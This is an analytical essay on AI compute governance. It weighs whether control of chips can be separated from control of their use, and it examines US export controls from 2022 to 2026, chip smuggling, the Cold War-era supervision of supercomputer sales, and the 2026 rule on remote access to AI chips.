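# Can Compute Be Governed Separately from Control over Its Use?

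## What it would mean to separate control of compute from control of its use

Compute is the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI), and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful of these chips to China. Other proposals would have governments register chips, license their use or build limits into the hardware. Such efforts are called compute governance. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues for it because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and that very few firms can make. Critics doubt that anyone can control such general-purpose hardware without also controlling the people who use it.

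Suppose a cloud company in Texas owns an Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor for AI, and keeps it in a rack in Malaysia. A software firm in Berlin rents the chip over the internet for about three days to adapt a language model to chemistry texts, and hopes to sell the result to drug companies. A rule about this chip could concern who possesses it (the Texan company), where it is (Malaysia), which customer has access to it (the Berlin firm), what workload runs on it (three days of training) or what the workload is for (the search for drugs). The disagreement is about these five objects of control.

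Each can change while the others stay the same. The cloud company can sell the chip without moving it, or rent it to someone else. The Berlin firm can run the same job for a client who wants a poison, which changes the job's purpose but nothing in the hardware.

Some of the five facts are also easier to learn than others. Sales records and a visit to the building establish who has the chip and where it is. The cloud company knows who pays for the chip, though perhaps not whom the payer is acting for. It knows less about the workload. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues note in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the longer paper, that an operator can see how many chips of what type a customer uses, when, and how much internet traffic passes through them. This can help distinguish training a model from running a finished one, since a model that serves the public needs constant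 traffic, while training data is usually stored on site. None of these records show the purpose, so somebody has to ask the customer or watch what the customer does.

Possession and location are facts about the machine, while workload and purpose are facts about its use. The customer's identity falls between the two. An official can bar a customer without reading anyone's code, so the ban can look like a rule about hardware, but the official has usually picked that customer because of the jobs he expects it to run. Sastry and colleagues, for example, describe US export controls as singling out countries and organisations on the theory that these are too likely to put compute to harmful use, because traditional enforcement can track who gets the chips but not what they do with them.

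Existing rules regulate different aspects of compute. US export controls on chips are based on a chip's specifications and destination, while a US rule of November 2026 deals with remote access, where customers use chips in someone else's data centre over a network. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, applied to the workload by requiring developers to report training runs above a certain size. Export law also has end-use controls, which depend on what a buyer will do with an item.

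### From the lithography machine to the rented server

Training makes a model by adjusting its internal numbers using a vast body of data. Inference runs the finished model to produce answers or actions. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but a popular service produces billions of answers, so inference also uses a lot of compute in total. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development, which includes training.

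Engineers measure the size of a workload in FLOP, which are arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part. An H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion of them per second at a precision common in training. If it achieves 30 per cent of that, as Sastry and colleagues assume in one of their estimates, one chip performs roughly 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. The executive order's threshold was 10^26 FLOP, which would occupy about 39,000 such chips for a hundred days.

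The supply chain for these chips has several chokepoints, which are steps controlled by so few firms or states that they can deny others access. Advanced chipmaking depends on lithography machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. The Dutch company ASML is the only one that makes these machines commercially, according to Finviz's *ASML's Latest EUV Breakthrough Puts Would-Be Rivals Further Behind*, which relays a Reuters report. Its customers include TSMC of Taiwan, a foundry (a manufacturer of chips that other companies design). TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share of the foundry market at 72.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9 per cent for Samsung and 5.4 per cent for SMIC of China. These figures cover all kinds of chips, so they are only a rough guide to AI chips.

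Among designers Nvidia leads. Its chips supply over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's count, and Google and Amazon, which have chips of their own, supply much of the rest. The 2024 paper gave Nvidia more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, a narrower category that leaves out Google's chips, so the two numbers do not by themselves show a decline. Google's chips are certainly growing in number: shipments doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, Epoch AI found, to 2 million H100-equivalents. (To get that unit, analysts divide a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's.)

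Most finished chips go to the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest fleets of data centres. According to Epoch AI's figures, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone has about a quarter, and all Chinese companies together have a little over 5 per cent. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and compute rented abroad.

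The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from cloud companies. On Epoch AI's median estimate, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, probably more than any other developer, but a regulator who knew only who owns the chips would barely notice it.

### Why chips make a convenient lever

According to Sastry and colleagues, compute is governable because people can detect it, deny others access to it and measure it, and because its supply chain is concentrated. They rate the other inputs to AI and the trained model on the same four properties.

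| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply-chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements and don't use a common scale, but the reasons for them are fairly concrete. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can photograph the building that houses it. OpenAI has since reported a total capacity of 1.9 gigawatts. Detection is still imperfect, because an owner might hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and most large data centres hold ordinary servers.

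People can be excluded from using compute because they must either hold the chip or rent it from someone who does, and the holder can cut the power or the network cable. Two people also cannot use the same computing power at the same time. Excluding people from data and algorithms is harder because a published file is easy to copy and nobody can recall the copies. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

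Measuring compute means counting chips and multiplying by their specifications. Outsiders can do this tolerably well from company accounts and press reports. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* uses such sources to estimate a world stock of more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Compute production is also more concentrated than the nuclear trade, according to a summary of the 2024 paper from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research institute. Some steps in the compute supply chain have one to three manufacturers, while each of the dual-use products that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59. The same summary estimates that data-centre AI chips were fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips made in 2022. Rules about them could therefore leave nearly all the world's computers unaffected.

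Most laws on dangerous products restrict harmful uses rather than inputs. Sastry and colleagues expect AI to have such laws too, but think they would be too weak against the gravest risks. Once a model exists, someone who steals or downloads it can run a copy on relatively few chips, and regulators will struggle to find it. Training a frontier model still takes a large and easily noticed amount of hardware, so Sastry and colleagues would intervene at that stage. Several of the paper's nineteen co-authors worked at OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in how governments regulate AI developers. Heim and colleagues acknowledge this concern and call the suspicion "healthy".

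The four properties describe machines much better than they describe what the machines are doing. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Google owns custom chips equivalent to 3.1 to 4.5 million H100s. Its range for the compute that Google's laboratory, Google DeepMind, used at the end of 2025 is proportionally wider, at about 1 to 2.5 million H100s, because outsiders cannot tell how Google divides its chips among the laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products. The size of a rented workload is a partial exception, since cloud companies must record it to bill by the chip-hour.

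### Two claims in one question

The claim that compute can be governed separately from its use can mean either of two things. The capability claim is that limiting hardware can restrict which AI systems people can build or run, without anyone inspecting or directing how they use the hardware they have. The power claim is that whoever controls such a limit need not gain power over the people who use compute.

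The capability claim can be true while the power claim is false, and vice versa. Suppose a state bans all sales of AI chips to a neighbouring country, and the ban stops the neighbour's companies from training a frontier model. The capability claim holds, because the ban worked without any official reading the companies' code. But the power claim fails, because the companies and their government now have a strong reason to please the state that could lift the ban, and that state can ask for concessions unrelated to AI.

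Suppose a treaty fixed how many AI chips anyone may link together at high speed, factories built the limit into every chip, and nobody had authority to grant exceptions. (Heim and colleagues discuss chips with roughly this kind of networking limit and say that none exists yet.) The power claim would come close to holding, because somebody would have to draft the treaty but nobody could sell exceptions afterwards. The capability claim would fail if developers learned to train strong models across many small clusters, or to get dangerous abilities out of small models, because the limit would then not keep any important capability from them.

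The two claims therefore need different evidence. Proof that an export ban had slowed a rival's AI would support the capability claim but would not settle the power claim. A cloud company's long record of not interfering with its customers is relevant to the power claim, but not to whether limiting chips holds back AI.

### Three forms of the critique

The argument from generality starts from the fact that an AI chip does arithmetic, and the same arithmetic serves good and bad ends. If nothing in the machine marks a use as forbidden, anyone who wants to bar that use would have to supervise the user. The writer Cory Doctorow drew this conclusion about computers in general. AI chips certainly have mixed uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes how hyperscalers rent them to customers, train their own models on them and use them to rank advertisements and search results. Many of the ranking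 systems are now large transformers, the same family of models as chatbots. Sastry and colleagues accept part of the premise. They write that no mechanism can distinguish "good AI" from "bad AI", and that a chip receives a sequence of very low-level instructions.

The word "chosen" limits the argument to rules that permit some uses and forbid others. It does not apply to a cap on the quantity of compute that is the same for everybody. The argument gains support if every scheme that works turns out to need access to the user's code, data or identity. It loses support if someone finds a method that blocks a class of jobs using facts the operator already has, such as chip-hours and traffic, or that lets customers prove compliance without disclosing anything else. The method would also have to work against customers who disguise their jobs.

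The argument from leakage is that a rule may begin with hardware alone but cannot stay there. People who lose access to chips turn to substitutes just outside the rule's terms, such as smuggled chips, larger numbers of weaker chips, or chips rented in another country. Each time regulators close one of these gaps, they add another object of control. Stopping resale requires them to track where chips are, and stopping rental requires them to identify customers. Because a permitted customer can run a forbidden job, they end up asking about workloads and purposes too. An early example is the "know your customer" duty for cloud companies, which researchers had proposed by 2023 to close a possible loophole in the export controls of October 2022. It would require the companies to establish who a customer is and who owns or controls it.

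One amendment does not establish a tendency. A series of amendments that each moved closer to regulating the user, with evasion as the official reason, would support the argument. It would be weakened if a rule covered only hardware for years and leaks stayed small. Leaks should be judged against the rule's aim, because a regulator can tolerate some smuggling if the smuggled chips do not provide the capability the rule was meant to withhold.

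The argument from the holder would still apply even if a hardware limit took no account of use and never leaked. A limit works only because someone can refuse access to compute. The concentration that makes refusal practical also leaves the decision with a few states and firms, while businesses, armies and research increasingly depend on compute. Their choices about who gets it are political whether or not they intend them to be, and people who fear a refusal may change their behaviour before anyone asks them to. Sastry and colleagues report related worries from Adam Thierer and Jeremy Howard, two critics of AI licensing, that licences for large-scale compute could centralise power and let powerful companies capture the regulator.

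Sastry and colleagues observed in 2024 that compute providers did not seem to use their position for political or ideological ends, but said they might in future. They also discuss a remedy in which several parties share the "start switch" for the riskiest training runs. This can be seen as spreading power, since no one can act alone, or as giving every party a veto over technical progress.

This argument would be stronger if a holder had refused compute, or threatened to, for reasons unrelated to the risk that justified the lever, or if users had changed their behaviour in anticipation. Court rulings or contracts that actually stopped a holder would weigh against it, as would a design that prevented the holder from choosing whom to cut off. The absence of such refusals or threats is, on its own, weaker evidence against it, particularly if the holder never had much to gain from refusing.

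## Export controls on chips

An export control is a legal duty to get a government's permission before sending an item abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on AI chips. An exporter has to establish how powerful the chip is, which country it is going to and where the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. Only the first of these facts concerns the hardware alone. If the sale is restricted, the exporter applies for a licence and officials decide whether to grant it.

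### How a chip comes to need a licence

The regulations measure a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP). The formula comes from a rule of October 2023 by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Manufacturers count this as two operations on their datasheets, which explains the 2 in the formula. The bit length is the size of the larger number being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores. If it works at several bit lengths, the exporter uses the highest result.

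Nvidia's datasheet lists the H100's speed as about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That figure counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. At 16 bits the chip performs half as many operations on numbers twice as long, so the TPP is the same. The rule disregards the doubled speed that Nvidia advertises for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros.

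A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under the strictest control. A threshold on TPP alone would let a buyer assemble the same computing power from more small chips, so BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon, or die, in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 comes under the same strict control if its density is at least 5.92. Exporters could ship weaker chips, in a band below these limits, to civilian buyers in China after notifying BIS and waiting 25 days for an objection.

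The table applies the 2023 thresholds to five Nvidia chips, using Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Sale to China under the 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Licence |
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Licence |
| L4 | 242 | 1,936 | 294 | 6.6 | Licence |
| RTX 4090 | 661 | 5,288 | 609 | 8.7 | Notice to BIS |
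| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Neither |

Nvidia's L4 is a small server chip that needs a licence only because of its performance density. The rules are easier on chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres, so a chip's legal status depends partly on its intended customers. The RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming computers, gets this easier treatment, while Nvidia's L40S server chip, which uses the same silicon design, needs a licence.

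Nvidia built the H20 for the Chinese market, and it stayed below the thresholds because they did not cover memory. The H20 reads from its memory very quickly, which matters a great deal when a trained model is producing answers. In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that the US government now required a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. The government's stated concern was one possible use, in a Chinese supercomputer, but the requirement applied to every buyer in China.

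After classifying the chip, the exporter looks up the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the most important here is D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. It has 22 members, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The 2023 rule required a licence for exports to all of them, to Macau, and to some other countries that BIS associated with national-security or missile-proliferation risks. Officials presumed denial for D:5 and Macau, meaning they would reject an application unless there was a strong reason to grant it. They presumed approval for most buyers in the other countries.

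An export may need a licence because of where the buyer's parent company is based, even if the destination doesn't require one. Suppose the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company had ordered a thousand H100s in 2024 for a building in Singapore. The destination alone did not then trigger a licence requirement, but the exporter needed a licence if it knew that the buyer's ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. Officials would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial, as they would for a shipment to Beijing.

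These rules also apply to chips that never enter the United States. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, but the United States claims jurisdiction over foreign products that depend on certain American technology or equipment. BIS therefore gave foundries a set of warning signs. For example, if a Chinese-owned customer submits a design with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the foundry should assume that the finished chip needs a licence until the foundry can show otherwise.

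### The rules of 2022 and 2023

The controls began with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which applied to China and Macau. It covered chips that reached 4,800 on an earlier version of the TPP scale and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower links but about the same processing power for AI. A year later, BIS concluded that chips the 2022 rule did not cover could train AI models nearly as well as those it did. It dropped the link-speed test and introduced one based on performance density.

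The 2022 rule mainly controlled where chips went, requiring a licence for a chip going to China. But from the start it also had an end-use control, which required a licence for many less advanced items if the exporter knew they were for a supercomputer in China. The regulations define a supercomputer as a machine that can perform at least 100 million billion 64-bit operations a second in a space of no more than about 1,180 cubic metres. An exporter therefore had to find out what sort of machine the buyer was building, but not what the buyer meant to calculate on it. Other parts of the export regulations, on military and weapons uses, do depend on purpose.

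The October 2023 rule also restricted who could possess the chips, based on where a company was headquartered. According to BIS, public reports had identified Chinese companies that bought chips through foreign subsidiaries and operated data centres outside China. The headquarters test was meant to stop these companies from training models on servers they owned abroad, but it did not apply to Chinese companies that rented time on someone else's servers. BIS knew about this gap and asked cloud companies to comment on possible "know your customer" duties, but it did not adopt a licensing rule for rented compute until November 2026.

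Within a year, the controls had moved from where the chip was to who owned it, and officials were already asking who had access to it. This fits the argument from leakage fairly well. However, regulators can also respond to evasion by describing the hardware better. They closed one gap by adding a performance density threshold, which didn't require anyone to learn more about the customer.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

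In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued a much broader set of controls, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which divided the world into three tiers. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, 18 allies were exempt from the restrictions, about 120 countries faced caps, and adversaries including China and Russia could not buy the chips at all.

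Most countries in the middle tier were capped at 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100 chips. A data-centre company could exceed the cap if BIS approved it as a "validated end user", which required meeting security standards. American companies with the widest form of this status had to keep at least three quarters of their AI computing power in the United States and close allies, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside that group.

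The rule also applied to model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) describes chips, weights and secure storage as the rule's three parts. A company needed a licence to export the weights of an unpublished model if training had taken more than 10^26 FLOP, the same figure as in the executive order of 2023. The control on weights therefore depended on the amount of computation used in training, while the caps depended on location. The conditions for data centres went well beyond location and covered how owners ran the buildings.

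Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. After protests from industry and US allies, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. The regulations remained in place until November 2026, when BIS formally rescinded most of them, including the worldwide licence requirement, the control on model weights and the programme for validated data centres, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

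Nobody enforced the rule, so there is no evidence of whether its caps would have held. Officials had begun with a list of chips that could not go to China. The rule shows that they had come to believe they needed to count chips in most of the world and supervise the data centres that held them. A later government found this expansion too burdensome and rescinded the rule, so the expansion was not inevitable. However, the same government then restricted rented compute, so it did not go back to a rule about hardware alone.

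### The H200 rule

Nvidia's H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so its TPP is also about 15,800. Until the end of 2025, officials reviewed applications to sell it to China under a presumption of denial. In December 2025, after a meeting with President Xi Jinping, President Trump said he would allow sales to approved customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. Officials would then review applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second case by case, if the exporter met a list of conditions.

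Several of the conditions concern hardware and supply. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment to confirm the chips' specifications. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take foundry capacity away from chips for American users. Measured in TPP, the exporter's total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of its shipments to US customers since the product's launch.

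Other conditions concern use. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons purposes, and that no barred party will have remote access to them. It must give BIS the buyer's description of how it screens its own customers. It must also list the intended remote users who are located in, or have parent companies in, China, Russia, Iran or one of five other places. An internet company in Beijing that rents out computing power would therefore have to tell the US government who many of its customers are.

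If the buyer is a cloud company, the conditions also cover what is trained on the chips. The company may not transfer model weights trained on them to anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. It also may not give a military user remote access to an algorithm trained on them. A model can therefore remain subject to American conditions long after its training has ended and the chips are being used for something else.

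These terms apply only to chips shipped from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same chips for a data centre in a third country, the presumption of denial still applies.

Few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached mainland China. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies. Each could buy up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived in mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). A month later, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 (Reuters, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*).

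By November, several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 chips each. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong and still needed the Chinese government's approval to enter the mainland, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which cites figures from Reuters. So the mainland had received at least tens of thousands, but nobody has published a total.

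Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out that this sum covers all Hopper-generation chips, not just the H200. If all of it had come from the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, they would have cost $4,000 each, far below any plausible price. Either most of that stock does not appear in the quarter's sales or the estimate is too high. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments but gave no reason.

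China's government restricted imports because it wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, so the American volume cap probably never limited sales. Low sales are therefore not evidence that the American conditions worked. There has also been little time to test the conditions on remote users and model weights.

### How many chips get through anyway

Estimates of diversion, the illegal movement of chips to buyers who could not get a licence, are very uncertain. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand diverted chips reached China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If the median is about right, smugglers brought more chips into China in 2024 than the number of H200s known to have been delivered to the mainland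 under licence in 2026.

The quantities proven in court cases are much smaller. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global had pleaded guilty to smuggling and export offences. According to prosecutors, the company exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $30,000 a chip, that is some 5,000 chips. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that another company, Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that provides computing power to Chinese customers, is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China.

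Prosecutors learn of only some smuggled shipments, so convictions give a minimum for the number of chips smuggled. Estimates of the total rest partly on press reports and traders' claims, which may exaggerate it. Even the minimum shows that chips are easier to count in a factory than after a few resales. This has led to proposals for chips that transmit their location.

### Why the controls stop harmless work

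Sastry and colleagues argue that export controls target buyers because officials can trace who receives a chip but not what it computes. Denying chips to a suspect buyer therefore also blocks harmless work, such as weather forecasting and medical research. On this view, officials could write narrower rules if they knew more about how buyers use chips.

Companies that misread the rules can add to the loss. One commenter told BIS that the 2022 rule was so complex that small businesses, and even large foreign ones, would "over-comply" and refuse legitimate sales. BIS disagreed that only a few experts could understand the rule, but simplified some of the calculations.

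The H200 rule is a good test of the explanation that lack of information is the obstacle. It lets Chinese companies buy powerful chips for civilian work if they disclose their customers and accept limits on use, which is roughly the trade one would expect if that explanation were right. But officials probably cannot see much more than before. Remote customers identify themselves to the buyer, who reports to Nvidia, which reports to BIS. BIS says it will check the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, though the only independent examiner the rule provides for is the laboratory that tests the chips before they leave the United States. The policy changed because the president changed his mind after months of lobbying by Nvidia, and no new way of observing workloads had appeared.

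The volume cap is harder still to reconcile with the explanation, because it applies even to a buyer that satisfies every condition on use. BIS says the conditions are partly meant to ensure that the destination country's advanced computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States. If that is the aim, the government is concerned with the total compute in China, and chips used for video recommendations count towards that total as much as chips in a weapons laboratory. Officials would therefore have a reason to keep the cap even if they could monitor every workload.

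The cap limits how much compute dishonest customers can misuse, which is a reasonable argument for having a cap. But that argument does not explain why this one rises with Nvidia's American sales and has no link to the amount of compute that a dangerous project needs. The cap has more to do with competition between two countries. Lack of information better explains the headquarters test and the lists of remote users.

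While BIS refused nearly all chip sales to China, it had little need to ask what Chinese buyers did with their chips. When it began to allow more sales under the H200 rule, it also began to collect the names of the buyers' customers and restrict their model weights. A flat ban on hardware can ignore use almost entirely, but it also stops harmless work. To allow more of that work, BIS had to look more closely at the people doing it.

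### Supercomputers under supervision

The United States has sold powerful computers abroad on condition that the buyers use them only for certain calculations. In the late 1980s, India wanted an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. The US government feared that Indian scientists might also use it for nuclear weapons or missiles. It approved the sale of a Cray X-MP/14, a less powerful model than the one India had asked for, and set conditions on its use.

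The export regulations of the 1990s listed the safeguards that officials could require for such sales. The buyer could run only the activities that the licence approved, and the seller could ship only software that supported them. The buyer had to station security staff at the computer, and the manufacturer had to provide people to guide them. The security staff were to supervise the machine round the clock, decide who could use it, read the usage logs daily and keep them for at least a year. If necessary, they could inspect a program before it ran, suspend a run and examine its output.

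The monitoring covered all five objects of control, including the workload and its purpose. But most of the monitors worked for the buyer or the seller, so the US government depended on their honesty. It could also send officials to visit the site after delivery. *Export Controls: Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found that these visits confirmed where a computer was but not how its owner used it, and that some governments did not allow them. Checking the use was possible, but it would have been costly and intrusive, and experts would have had to analyse the computer's internal data.

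The conditions lapsed for most buyers because the machines changed. *Building on the Basics* (Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart, 1995), a study that the Clinton administration used when it revised the controls, argued that a government can control a computer only if it is large, expensive, rare and dependent on its manufacturer. A Cray of the 1980s met this description. By the mid-1990s, manufacturers were using ordinary microprocessors to build computers of similar speed and selling so many through dealers that officials could not post guards next to all of them. For civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, the speed above which an exporter needed a licence rose from 7 billion theoretical operations a second in 1996 to 190 billion in 2002.

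The auditors were not convinced that the case for relaxing the controls was complete. In the 1998 report, they objected that the study offered little empirical evidence that the computers were uncontrollable, and that nobody had properly assessed how countries of concern might use them. But in *Export Controls: System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), the same office agreed that the measure of speed was outdated, partly because buyers could link many unrestricted computers into a powerful cluster. Performance density is meant to address much the same problem inside AI chips.

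Traces of the old system survive in the regulations that BIS amended in 2023, which still refer exporters of certain computers to special reporting rules for checks after shipment. AI data centres are in some ways more like the Cray sites than the workstations that replaced them, since they are large, expensive and dependent on a few suppliers. But a weather centre had a small group of known users, while a cloud company may run jobs for thousands of customers at once. The H200 rule relies on the cloud company to know its customers. It neither requires anyone to inspect their jobs before they run nor gives anyone the power to stop one.

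## Rules on renting chips remotely

A company that rents computing power does not receive a chip. In 2009 BIS advised that its regulations did not apply to such rentals, because the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Under this advice, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could still pay to use one. The advice, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as widely cited, accounts for most of the gap left by the chip controls.

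The headquarters test of October 2023 narrowed this gap without clearly closing it. It covered chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, but the rule did not specify whether that included chips in a Malaysian-owned data centre with a tenant in Beijing, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

In May 2025, when BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, it also issued a policy statement about cloud providers. Under the statement, supplying chips to a provider that trained models for a Chinese company raised a red flag (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025). In export law, a red flag is a sign of a possible violation that the exporter must investigate before going ahead. Here, the possible violation was helping with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A supplier that could rule this out was, in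 principle, free to sell, so the legality of a rental then depended largely on its purpose.

Chinese companies used the gap extensively. National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips as data centres opened there to serve customers in China. Import figures measure these rentals poorly, because some of the chips served other customers and smugglers probably took some to China. Individual deals give a better idea of the scale. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, in a Jakarta data centre. An Indonesian telecoms company had bought the chips for about $100 million. That month the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asia.

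### Early plans to identify cloud customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, 2023) proposes a "know your customer" (KYC) duty for cloud companies, modelled on the rules for banks. The duty would apply only above a certain amount of compute, so most customers would not notice it. Providers would keep records on large customers and report high-risk ones to the government.

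Egan and Heim thought that controls on rented compute could be more precise than a ban on selling chips. A government could limit how much compute a customer gets and suspend access at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip after selling it. This is an advantage if the aim is to restrict capabilities, but it also means that someone else can stop a customer's project halfway through.

The Commerce Department proposed a rule along these lines in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, including those who came through foreign resellers, and to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal did not bar Chinese customers or apply to foreign operators that had bought their own chips, such as the one in Jakarta.

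The department had not issued a final version by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order on AI that had called for the reports on training runs. The identity checks rested on a separate order, which Trump had signed at the end of his first term. But when BIS eventually restricted remote access, it used its powers over exports rather than that order.

Members of Congress doubted that those powers were enough. The Remote Access Security Act would have extended the export-control statute to cover access to chips through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed one version in September 2024 and another in January 2026. WilmerHale notes that BIS had pressed for the bill, but the bill had not become law when BIS acted.

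### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026, the day it was published. It is an interim final rule, which means it applies while the bureau is still collecting comments. The comment period ends in January 2027. The rule refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", following an executive order that changed the government's term.

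The rule adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows, or has reason to know, that the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to a restricted company. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, such as China. BIS reviews licence applications case by case.

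A large amount means more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", which is the sum of the TPP of all the chips that restricted companies can use. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the limit. Going by Nvidia's specifications, INF Tech's chips in Jakarta would total about seven times the limit. WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" and says the AI Diffusion Rule would have let exporters ship more than twice that amount without a licence as a low-volume order.

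TPP is a rate, so the threshold limits how many chips a tenant can use at once, but not for how long. A tenant with 700 H100s for a year gets more than 300 times as much computation as a tenant with 800 for a day, but only the second has to rent from a licensed provider.

A tenant could try to avoid the threshold by spreading its chips over several buildings. BIS therefore adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", sites connected so that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to work out whether BIS would count their sites together, and whether to serve Chinese customers from separate facilities. The definition does not seem to cover a Chinese company that rents 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators. How serious this gap is depends on how well developers can use scattered clusters.

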